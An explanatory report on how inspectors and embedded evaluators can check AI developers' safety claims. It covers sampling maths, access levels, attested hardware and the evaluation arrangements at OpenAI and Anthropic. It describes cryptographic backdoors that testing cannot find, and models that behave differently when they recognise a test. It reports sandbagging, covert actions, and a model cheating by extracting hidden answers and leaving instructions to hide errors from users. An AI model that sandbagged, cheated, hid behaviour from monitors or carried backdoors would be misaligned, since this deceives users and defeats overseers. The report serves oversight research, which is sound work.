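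Seth and Sankarapu sort claims by the kind of evidence that suits them. In their table, tests of a model's behaviour are enough to support claims that its bias is limited, that it is robust, or that it has a capability. These tests are not enough to show that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive, because a model that hides an objective during testing can produce the same results as a model without one. For these claims, Seth and Sankarapu also want evidence from inside the model, but they concede that the methods for obtaining it are still too immature to provide sufficient evidence on their own.

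The argument is strongest for a model that hides its objective perfectly. A model that sometimes slips would eventually leave a different record, so a long search that finds nothing still provides some evidence. Their table also has no row for the absence of a dangerous capability, which was the claim at issue in most of the reports Stein-Perlman criticised. Elsewhere they accept behavioural tests for narrow limits on capability but reject them for catastrophic capability, and the boundary between the two is unclear.

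Seth and Sankarapu compiled an inventory of 21 instruments to show that governments already rely on fragile claims. It contains 17 laws and policies from at least 13 jurisdictions and four entries for comparison, including a vetoed Californian bill. They found that none of the seven instruments they discuss in detail consistently matches the evidence it presumes with the access independent evaluators have. They gave California's SB 53 the worst rating. They acknowledge that these ratings depend on judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal text. The paper reports no new experiments. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their position if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release using behavioural tests alone.

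One reply is that aviation and medicine also accept systems on probabilistic evidence, so better tests and safety cases should be enough for AI. Seth and Sankarapu agree for claims that break down into checkable parts. They disagree for hidden objectives because engineers know comparatively well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which these systems operate, whereas frontier AI does not yet have such limits.

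They recommend that regulators treat the two groups of claims differently, and the two-tier design can do this by limiting random sampling to claims that an inspector can check separately. Suppose 300 of the 400 claims are of this kind and the other 100 are shared assumptions, broad inferences and absence claims. The inspector would examine all 100 and a random sample of 54 from the 300. The sample would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a 5 per cent defect rate, but this result would apply only to the 300. The inspector would make 154 examinations in total, compared with 105 under the stratified plan.

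An inspector may be able to examine an absence claim without being able to verify it, so the developer may have to certify something narrower. Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot scheme that would accept only claims that a model reliably does a stated thing in a stated context, and the verifier must be able to settle each claim using test cases it controls. "The model has no hidden objective" would not qualify. A developer could instead certify that it searched a named version of the model for hidden objectives by stated methods and found none. An inspector can check every part of that statement, but whoever decides on the release still has to judge how much risk remains.

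## The objection that inspectors without model access cannot see the important defects

If a developer certifies that it searched a named version of its model for hidden objectives and found none, an inspector needs access to that version to check the claim properly. An inspector who has only the search report can tell whether the report is complete and consistent, but not whether the search would have found a hidden objective if there were one. Many of the most important claims are like this, so an inspector without model access could sample the defective claims and still find nothing wrong.

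### How a low *q* limits detection

An inspector finds a given defect with probability (*n*/*N*) × *q*, so the chance of missing it is 1 − *q* × *n*/*N*. If there are *d* defects and the inspector misses each one independently, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

*D* ≈ 1 − (1 − *q* × *n*/*N*)^*d*

Vets use the same formula when they test part of a herd for a disease, with the sensitivity of the diagnostic test in place of *q*. *Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant 2012) lists it with the version for testing every animal, in which *n*/*N* is 1. The table shows the results of both formulas for a safety case with 400 claims.

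| *q* | 8 defects, 124 claims inspected | 8 defects, all 400 inspected | 1 defect, all 400 inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 81% | 99.9% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 54% | 94% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 57% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 8% | 1% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An inspector with a moderately low *q* can make up for it by examining more claims. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 20 defects, an inspector with a *q* of 0.3 needs 186 inspections instead of 56. With eight defects, the formula gives 417 inspections, which is more than the number of claims. When *q* is close to zero, a larger sample barely helps, and only better access or better methods will.

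The table also uses the same *q* for every claim. Suppose the inspector recognises 90 per cent of defects in 300 claims about records and procedures, but only 5 per cent in 100 claims about the model's hidden properties. The average *q* is 0.69, and if eight defects are spread randomly across the list, 124 inspections have an 85 per cent chance of finding at least one. If all eight are among the 100 difficult claims, the chance is 12 per cent, and inspecting all 100 raises it only to 34 per cent. A developer hiding defects would put them among the difficult claims, and honest mistakes are probably concentrated there too, because the developer's own staff also find those claims hard to check.

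Sergeant's formula also assumes no false alarms. If an inspector with a *q* of 0.3 wrongly objects to one sound claim in twenty, inspecting 124 claims from a list with eight defects will produce, on average, about six false alarms and less than one real finding. The developer could then reasonably dispute most of the inspector's report.

### What each level of access can check

An inspector who has only documents can check whether the developer followed a procedure. If the developer claims that a second team member wrote a dissent report before a training run, for example, the inspector can confirm that the report exists, that it is dated before the run and that the training team answered its points.

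Inspection without model access tests whether the developer's records are consistent. Suppose the developer reports that agents failed to escape the sandbox in all 5,000 attempts. If the daily logs show only 4,600 attempts, the inspector has found a defect. But the logs could add up to 5,000 whether the developer ran the attempts properly, ran them against the wrong sandbox or invented them. Checking records is a good way to find careless record-keeping, and it can expose a lie if several people kept separate records and failed to coordinate. It is unlikely to expose a false account written entirely by one person. Only an outside record, such as a cloud provider's bill for the attempts, might contradict that account.

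Black-box access lets the inspector check whether a test score is reproducible. If the developer reports that its model answered 31 per cent of a set of virology questions correctly, the inspector can submit the same questions and compare the results. Because language models usually answer with some randomness, the inspector should decide beforehand how large a difference would count as a defect. A matching score confirms the reported number but is weak evidence of how the model would answer questions outside the test.

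An inspector with partial internal access can much more easily show that a dangerous capability is present. Suppose the claim is about whether a model can break into a well-defended computer network. The public version may refuse to try, so the inspector learns nothing about its ability. Testing a version without the usual safety mitigations can show what the model is able to do, and its chain of thought may reveal whether it was really trying. One clear success is enough to show that the capability exists, but even a hundred failures could be due to poor prompts or too little computing power.

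White-box access matters most for the claim that a model has no hidden objective. Training can stop a model from expressing an objective without removing it, and the model's activations might still show signs of it. But even full access cannot prove the claim. NAPPO, which sets plant-protection standards for North America, states that sampling can never prove that a pest is absent, only that it is rarer than some level. The guide to epiR, a software package for planning disease surveys, makes an exception if someone examines every member of the population with a perfect test. For a model, the population is every input it could receive, and no perfect test for hidden objectives exists. The claim therefore remains what Seth and Sankarapu call "fragile assurance", even for an inspector who has the weights.

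### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Cryptographers have proved that *q* can be practically zero for one type of defect, the backdoor, however many tests the inspector runs. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behaviour when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how a dishonest trainer could plant one in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) so that nobody with black-box access could find it.

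"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on a random selection of past applications and finds it accurate. The company could still secretly sell applicants instructions for altering a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model always approves the loan. Random spot checks would not reveal this because ordinary applications almost never contain these alterations.

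The method relies on digital signatures, which people use to prove that a message came from them. The trainer keeps a private key that creates signatures and builds a matching public key into the model. The public key can only check signatures. The model checks whether certain unimportant digits of the input form a valid signature for the rest. If they do, it gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the original model. An inspector would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. If one string in 2^128 were valid, an inspector who guessed a billion strings a second for the age of the universe would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding a valid one.

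The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security already does. The proof also implies that comparing the suspect model with a clean copy would not help an inspector find the backdoor. An inspector who obtained some triggered inputs could not use them to make new ones, and the trainer can build the backdoor so that further training does not remove it.

This proof does not cover an inspector who can look inside the network, where the part that checks signatures might be visible. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved a second result for inspectors who have the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple networks. In that result, the trainer follows the normal procedure and tampers only with the random numbers used to start it. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that this proof requires a single-layer network whose weights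 come from a known random distribution, so it does not apply to a model already trained in the usual way.

Other researchers later extended the result to language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), using obfuscation, a cryptographic method of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell how it works. The method remains impractical, according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*.

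Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to networks with many layers. The weights of their backdoored and honest networks have almost the same distribution, so even unlimited computing power would barely help an inspector tell them apart. The backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs that produce nearly the same output. But the construction requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix, and the later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. Language models normally learn their first layer in training, so the proof does not directly apply to them.

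*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) presents a contrary result about attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. Such an attacker can install a trigger rule only if the training procedure learns the rule from those examples. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same procedure and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

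But an inspector would rarely start with a collection of known triggers, and Kaneko stresses that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different problem from detecting a backdoor. The result is more useful after an incident, when investigators have examples to work from.

People can also remove some backdoors without detecting them, using only black-box access to the model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* for problems whose correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. For such problems, a developer could certify that it applied the removal procedure instead of certifying that no backdoor exists, and an inspector could check the first claim much more easily. No one has shown that open-ended conversation has the necessary structure.

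All these theorems concern deliberately planted backdoors. An objective that a model picked up by accident has no cryptography protecting it, so an inspector with good enough methods might find it. But if a developer or rogue employee is determined to hide something, the 2022 theorem rules out any guarantee based on black-box tests alone.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can behave differently under inspection even without a planted trigger, because it may infer from an artificial scenario that someone is testing it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, argues that outside evaluators should now assume that models always make this inference and that it affects the results. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, describe models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta remarking during evaluations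 that they might be in a test.

The best evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes from an experiment by Apollo and OpenAI on OpenAI's model o3. The researchers edited the model's chain of thought and measured how often it took covert actions. The rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when they removed the model's reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such reasoning.

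An inspector can compensate for a reduction of this size by running more tests. If every test run had the same independent chance of a covert action, ten runs at 24.2 per cent would give a 94 per cent chance of seeing at least one. At 13.2 per cent, ten runs would give a 76 per cent chance, and 20 runs would restore the 94 per cent chance. More testing does not help if a model takes no covert actions whenever it suspects a test, because the inspector will then observe none.

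Reading a model's chain of thought reveals a suspicion of being tested only if the model writes it down. Anthropic found signs of unspoken test recognition in the activations of its model Mythos Preview in 6.5 per cent of cases, while the model mentioned being tested in 0.8 per cent. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to test recognition, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

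Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have the model's raw chain of thought and activations, versions with fewer safeguards, the right to train the model further, and any tools the developer's own testers use to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo conducts such evaluations itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Its evidence shows that deeper access can reveal things ordinary testing misses, but the o3 experiment required only the ability to edit the model's reasoning, which is less than full white-box access.

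### What investigators found with more access

If access were the main obstacle, investigators with access should find most hidden behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring *q*. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to confess to it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the behaviour each time.

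With ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent by having a second model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. They raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on some of the easier models, but one technique meant to make models more honest reduced overall success to 22.3 per cent. On the models with the strongest training against confession, tools that worked well elsewhere often helped little or reduced success.

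These results weaken the case for white-box access but don't refute it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to deny a behaviour, whereas Apollo is mainly worried about models that recognise tests. The best black-box tool also bypassed the normal chat format, which a public product may not allow, so an inspector could still need the developer's cooperation. A stronger investigator might succeed more often, since the agent ran on a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. But the agent had been told there was something to find, so success rates may be lower in a real inspection. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure false alarms.

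False alarms were the main problem in an exercise by researchers from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes two games. In each, a red team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in tests, and a blue team had to identify those that did. The blue team did reasonably well in the trial game, where the red team made only a token effort at disguise, but it still missed one sandbagging model.

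In the final game, two of the five models were sandbagging. The blue team had 160 hours of staff time and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. It classified only one model correctly. It suspected all three benign models, including two that the red team had given odd but harmless behaviors, and cleared one of the two sandbagging models. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

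Examining activations was more informative than reading transcripts, but the blue team didn't trust the method enough to rely on it. Training worked better, since a single correct demonstration of a test task brought out the sandbagging models' full ability on that task. It also improved the scores of some models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This ambiguity matters less to an inspector checking for a dangerous capability, since training can reveal the capability whether or not the model was hiding it.

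Taylor and colleagues offer no quantitative guarantee, because ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate. The red team also trained its models to underperform, which may have made them harder to catch than models that learn to sandbag by accident. But a model that underperforms to pursue its own goals might respond less readily to training.

An inspector with unusually good access may still fail to obtain a usable number. In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. It had the final model, a second version that OpenAI called "railfree", the raw chain of thought and OpenAI's answers to questions about risk. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But the model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same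 way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such cases:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can reliably measure |

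METR considered none of these figures robust. It had already caught the cheating, and the difficulty was deciding how to score it, so access to the weights would not have solved the problem. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and on the general trend in AI capabilities. An inspector who certified that conclusion would therefore have relied partly on the developer's word.

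OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the report. METR said that the review did not change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR found the misbehaviour it saw somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported several incidents. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would not know whether the model had improved or had learned to avoid detection. It argued that pre-release tests cannot determine which without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

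### Checking that it is the right model

Even a thorough examination has little value if the developer, through fraud or by picking the wrong checkpoint, supplied a different model from the one its customers use. An inspector with black-box access to both could send them the same inputs and compare the answers. That would probably reveal a mix-up, but the theorem on signatures means a dishonest developer could make two different models that no such comparison would distinguish.

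An inspector who can read the model files can use a cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The developer would include the hash of the weights in its signed declaration. The inspector would later check that the model under examination and the model in use both have that hash. Publishing a hash does not reveal the weights.

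A match proves that the two files are identical, but not that the model is safe. A model's behaviour in use also depends on the instructions the developer gives it, the filters around it and the tools it can use. Switching off a filter would not change the hash of the weights, so the declaration needs hashes of these other parts as well.

The developer could also hash its test logs before the inspector draws the sample. Any later changes to the logs would then be detectable, but the logs might have been false from the start.

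Hashing is the most mature of the technical measures and needs only standard software. The practical difficulty is organisational, because each change to a model produces a new hash and somebody has to decide whether the old examination still applies. Hashes by themselves also don't help customers or black-box inspectors, who can't see which file produces the answers they receive.

### Examining a model without taking it away

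Developers have good reasons not to hand their models to outsiders, since a leak could deprive them of their most valuable property and give criminals an unprotected model. One answer is to let inspectors work on machines the developer controls. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of secret. Training data and long records of a model's reasoning are valuable only in bulk, so a developer can protect them by limiting how much data leaves the machine. But a new training method may fit into a few sentences, and only a confidentiality agreement can stop an inspector who has read them from passing them on.

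Secure access of this kind raises *q* by letting inspectors run examinations they otherwise could not. It can include checkpoints and training data, some of which OpenAI's November agreements cover. Checkpoints matter because a model might show a worrying tendency midway through training and hide it by the end. But this access does not prove which model is on the machine, so inspectors still need a trustworthy way to check the hashes.

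In July 2026 Apollo Research was still proposing small pilots for the most sensitive material, using older training runs or only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints. In the simplest version, which could start immediately, the developer would run the evaluator's tests on its own checkpoints and return the results. Apollo also admitted that, even with perfect access, nobody yet knows how to test correctly for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals.

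When a developer runs the tests itself, attested hardware can give the inspector some assurance that the results are genuine. The hardware contains an enclave, a sealed part of the computer whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how to run an evaluation in one. The developer loads an encrypted copy of its model, and the inspector loads an encrypted test. The enclave runs the test without revealing the model to the inspector or the test to the developer. The hardware then signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model and the test.

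The signed statement proves that a particular test on a particular model gave a particular result. If the developer later runs the model for customers in the same kind of enclave, customers can also confirm that they are using the model the inspector tested. This largely solves the problem of model identity, at least for people who trust the company that made the hardware. Using an enclave doesn't improve a poor test, and a model that recognises tests can still do so inside one.

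Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, which is far smaller than frontier models. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80, about 48 times as much as on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). The prototype processed 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU, so 3,000 tests of 1,000 tokens each would take 19 days instead of four hours. Most of the extra cost came from using a general-purpose processor, and they expected a version with suitable GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary processing. But the secure hardware they considered could not spread a model across several GPUs, as frontier models require. The prototype shows that the idea works on a small scale, but an inspector in 2026 could not assume that it would work for a frontier model.

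Neither hashes nor attested tests would reveal a backdoor that a developer planted during training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggested verifying the training itself. The developer would prove mathematically that it had followed an agreed procedure, using random numbers that the inspector supplied or could check. This would block the white-box backdoors they described, which depend on tampering with those numbers. But producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training, which makes it unattractive for a frontier model. The proof also requires a fixed procedure, whereas developers often change their data and repair faulty environments during a run.

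## The case for evaluators working inside the company

Developers change their models so often that an occasional inspection may be out of date before anyone reads the results. For example, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards and that its own tests confirmed the fix. AISI could not properly test the final version, so outsiders had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked.

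Instead of self-assessment plus sampled inspection, many evaluators want developers to accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with continuing access to its systems and staff.

### What a periodic inspection can miss

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors can be right about everything they examined but wrong about the company, which they call an abstraction error. This can happen in four ways. Auditors may examine the public model while a riskier internal one runs with broader permissions. They may test a configuration that the developer later changes, such as by adding a tool or relaxing a filter. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may do harm as part of an agent. Finally, a company may protect its public product well but leave the model's weights exposed to thieves,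 who could run the model without safeguards.

If the developer's list describes one product at one time, drawing a larger sample from it does not correct these errors. Evaluators who stay inside the company can notice when a new internal model appears or a filter is relaxed. Brundage and colleagues would limit continuous automated monitoring to things that change quickly, such as a model's behaviour and configuration. They would review slower-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, periodically and also after a release or a serious incident.

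Apollo Research expects tests of the finished model to be insufficient for detecting scheming, so it proposes "training-run assessments", which also cover checkpoints, training transcripts, reward signals and how the developer responded to warning signs. An inspector who arrives after training can examine this material only if the developer kept it.

According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, many safety researchers, including Apollo's, think embedded observers could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody can test this, and an observer who noticed a weak point in the sandbox would still have needed someone at OpenAI to act on the warning.

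### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), published in January 2026, describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At each higher level, auditors check more for themselves and take less on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors take on trust | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some documents and interviews | Most of what the company tells them | Achievable |
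| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial internal access, samples of logs, interviews across several teams | That the areas they sampled are representative, and that the company is not actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
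| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; verified hardware, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | That nobody has a completely new method of evasion or an unknown way to break well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels were conditional on significant investment beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At AAL-2, auditors verify most or all of a safety case and can catch carelessness or cherry-picked test results, but they would probably not discover a secret training run.

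Auditors make a large assumption if they treat sampled areas as representative when the company helped choose them. They can avoid this assumption by choosing the areas at random.

### Organising the work around claims

Employee-level access gives evaluators far more material than they can read, so they need a way to decide what to look for. Apollo's approach is to start from stated claims and try to verify or falsify each one. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described outside assessments as a way to "confirm or provide additional evidence" for safety claims. Apollo gives equal weight to looking for evidence against such claims.

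Suppose a developer claims that its model has not tried to switch off its monitoring during internal use. One confirmed attempt would disprove this. If evaluators find none, they can report which records they searched, for which period and by what method, so that readers can judge how strong the evidence is. A general report on the company's safety culture would be harder to check. But evaluators who focus on testing specific claims have less reason to look for dangers that none of the claims mentions.

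### The evaluators' minimum conditions

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access" to his company's internal systems. Six days after Altman's promise, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions:

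1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. AI developers do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and do not make payment depend on the findings.
2. Each developer accepts several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the developer's board without a filter. The developer can request redactions only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
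4. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the developer's senior staff who assess comparable risks, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. This includes candid private conversations with relevant employees.

The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and people from METR, Transluce and other evaluation groups that would gain access and influence. They describe embedded evaluation as a complement to other outside oversight. The letter does not mention random selection, and its fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation but not the employees who talk to them.

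### What METR could check at Anthropic and elsewhere

Evaluators had obtained some of this access before September. In October 2025 METR published a review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, which assessed the risk that its models would secretly work against the company or its customers. METR read the unredacted report, examined its arguments and evidence in detail and agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk. It had more access than in any of its earlier evaluations, and Anthropic was more open about its redactions than developers had been before.

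A review of a safety case tests whether its conclusion follows from its evidence. But the company wrote the safety case and chose the evidence. A reviewer can notice missing evidence and ask for it, but mostly has to trust that the company ran its experiments as described.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with later reports. For a report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again received the unredacted text and other materials, and its published review describes the redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on another Anthropic report, draws on five passages the public cannot read, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to indicate where private evidence influenced its conclusions, so readers who can't check that evidence can at least see where they are relying on METR.

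METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was the largest exercise before the autumn. It examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

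METR could test the models' abilities itself, but it relied on what the companies told it for much of what it wrote about internal use and monitoring. Anthropic was a partial exception, because a METR employee had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the company's monitoring systems.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its confidential information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public text, but they could redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR noted a redaction explicitly only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

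METR also let companies leave without public notice at any point before they approved the use of their confidential information. All four named companies stayed to the end, but if a fifth had taken part, disliked its private report and left, the public would not know. Such a report may therefore include only companies that were content with their results. An inspection that companies can leave without public notice also cannot deter them, because a company that expects a bad finding can withdraw.

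METR acknowledged other compromises. It depends on good relationships with companies, so it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It stood by its conclusions, but said the pilot was not designed to provide "robust accountability". The companies had no veto in the pilot, but a month later METR (2026) again needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

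### Two arrangements at OpenAI

OpenAI first tried embedded evaluation in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the computers they used never left the premises. They found several ways agents could have escaped monitoring or security restrictions.

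In three weeks, two people found real defects in a system that OpenAI's own staff had built and checked, which is good evidence that inside access raises *q*. The publication terms left outsiders with little of that evidence. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

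In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo's part is the most detailed. As thezvi reports from the two organisations' announcements, six Apollo evaluators will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will assess four claims:

- Training gave the models no incentive for subversion.
- Demanding tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke it, do not bring out subversive behaviour.
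- No model has tried to subvert anything while OpenAI was using it internally.
- If a model did reason its way to subversion, that reasoning could be detected.

The first three are claims that something is absent, and they depend heavily on the fourth. If a model could plan subversion without leaving any trace in its reasoning, a search that found no attempts would be much weaker evidence that there were none. The claims are not trivial, since OpenAI itself found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for later versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

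The evaluators will see relevant code, datasets and training runs, and can query intermediate checkpoints. Their access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold or redact anything merely because it is unfavourable. Redactions may still remove some of the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, in which case Apollo can explain how they limit what readers can assess.

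Conversations with staff follow stricter rules. OpenAI selects the employees who may talk to Apollo, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also needs OpenAI's attestation, or independent proof, before it can publish what employees say. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but the public would not learn what the employee said.

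The other three agreements are with METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and will set its own priorities within that run. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Goodfire will study the models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety.

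Many safety researchers say this falls well short of Altman's promise, according to an NPR report on Boise State Public Radio's website. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read Slack, where OpenAI's employees message each other. An evaluator who could read those informal messages might learn about a problem that nobody put in a report. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

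### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic had announced its own arrangement in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

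METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in that tier, is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Embedded evaluators can therefore have very different powers, even within one company.

| Arrangement | People and time | Subject | Control over publication |
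|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | METR, one month | Rogue deployments at four developers | No company veto, but redactions and silent exit |
| Pilot at OpenAI | Two researchers, three weeks | Agent monitoring | Broad summary only, with redactions the evaluators could not disclose |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Four agreed claims | OpenAI may redact evidence, and Apollo may explain the effect |
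| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and practices | No veto, and METR may publicly dispute redactions |

METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to the Forum's conditions. It still falls short of AAL-3, under which auditors could examine anything, including the model's architecture.

### Cost, funding and independence

Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $5 million in a little over two hours. The cost is a bigger burden for evaluators with smaller budgets. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report that running several agents on a single hacking benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars, not counting engineers' time.

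People may be scarcer than money. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He contrasted them with the teams of examiners who work inside large banks, a comparison Anthropic itself had used. Krell's firm sells security services, so he has an interest in more testing, but the arithmetic supports him. Six people have about 500 working days in four months, which is little more than one day for each claim in a safety case with 400 claims.

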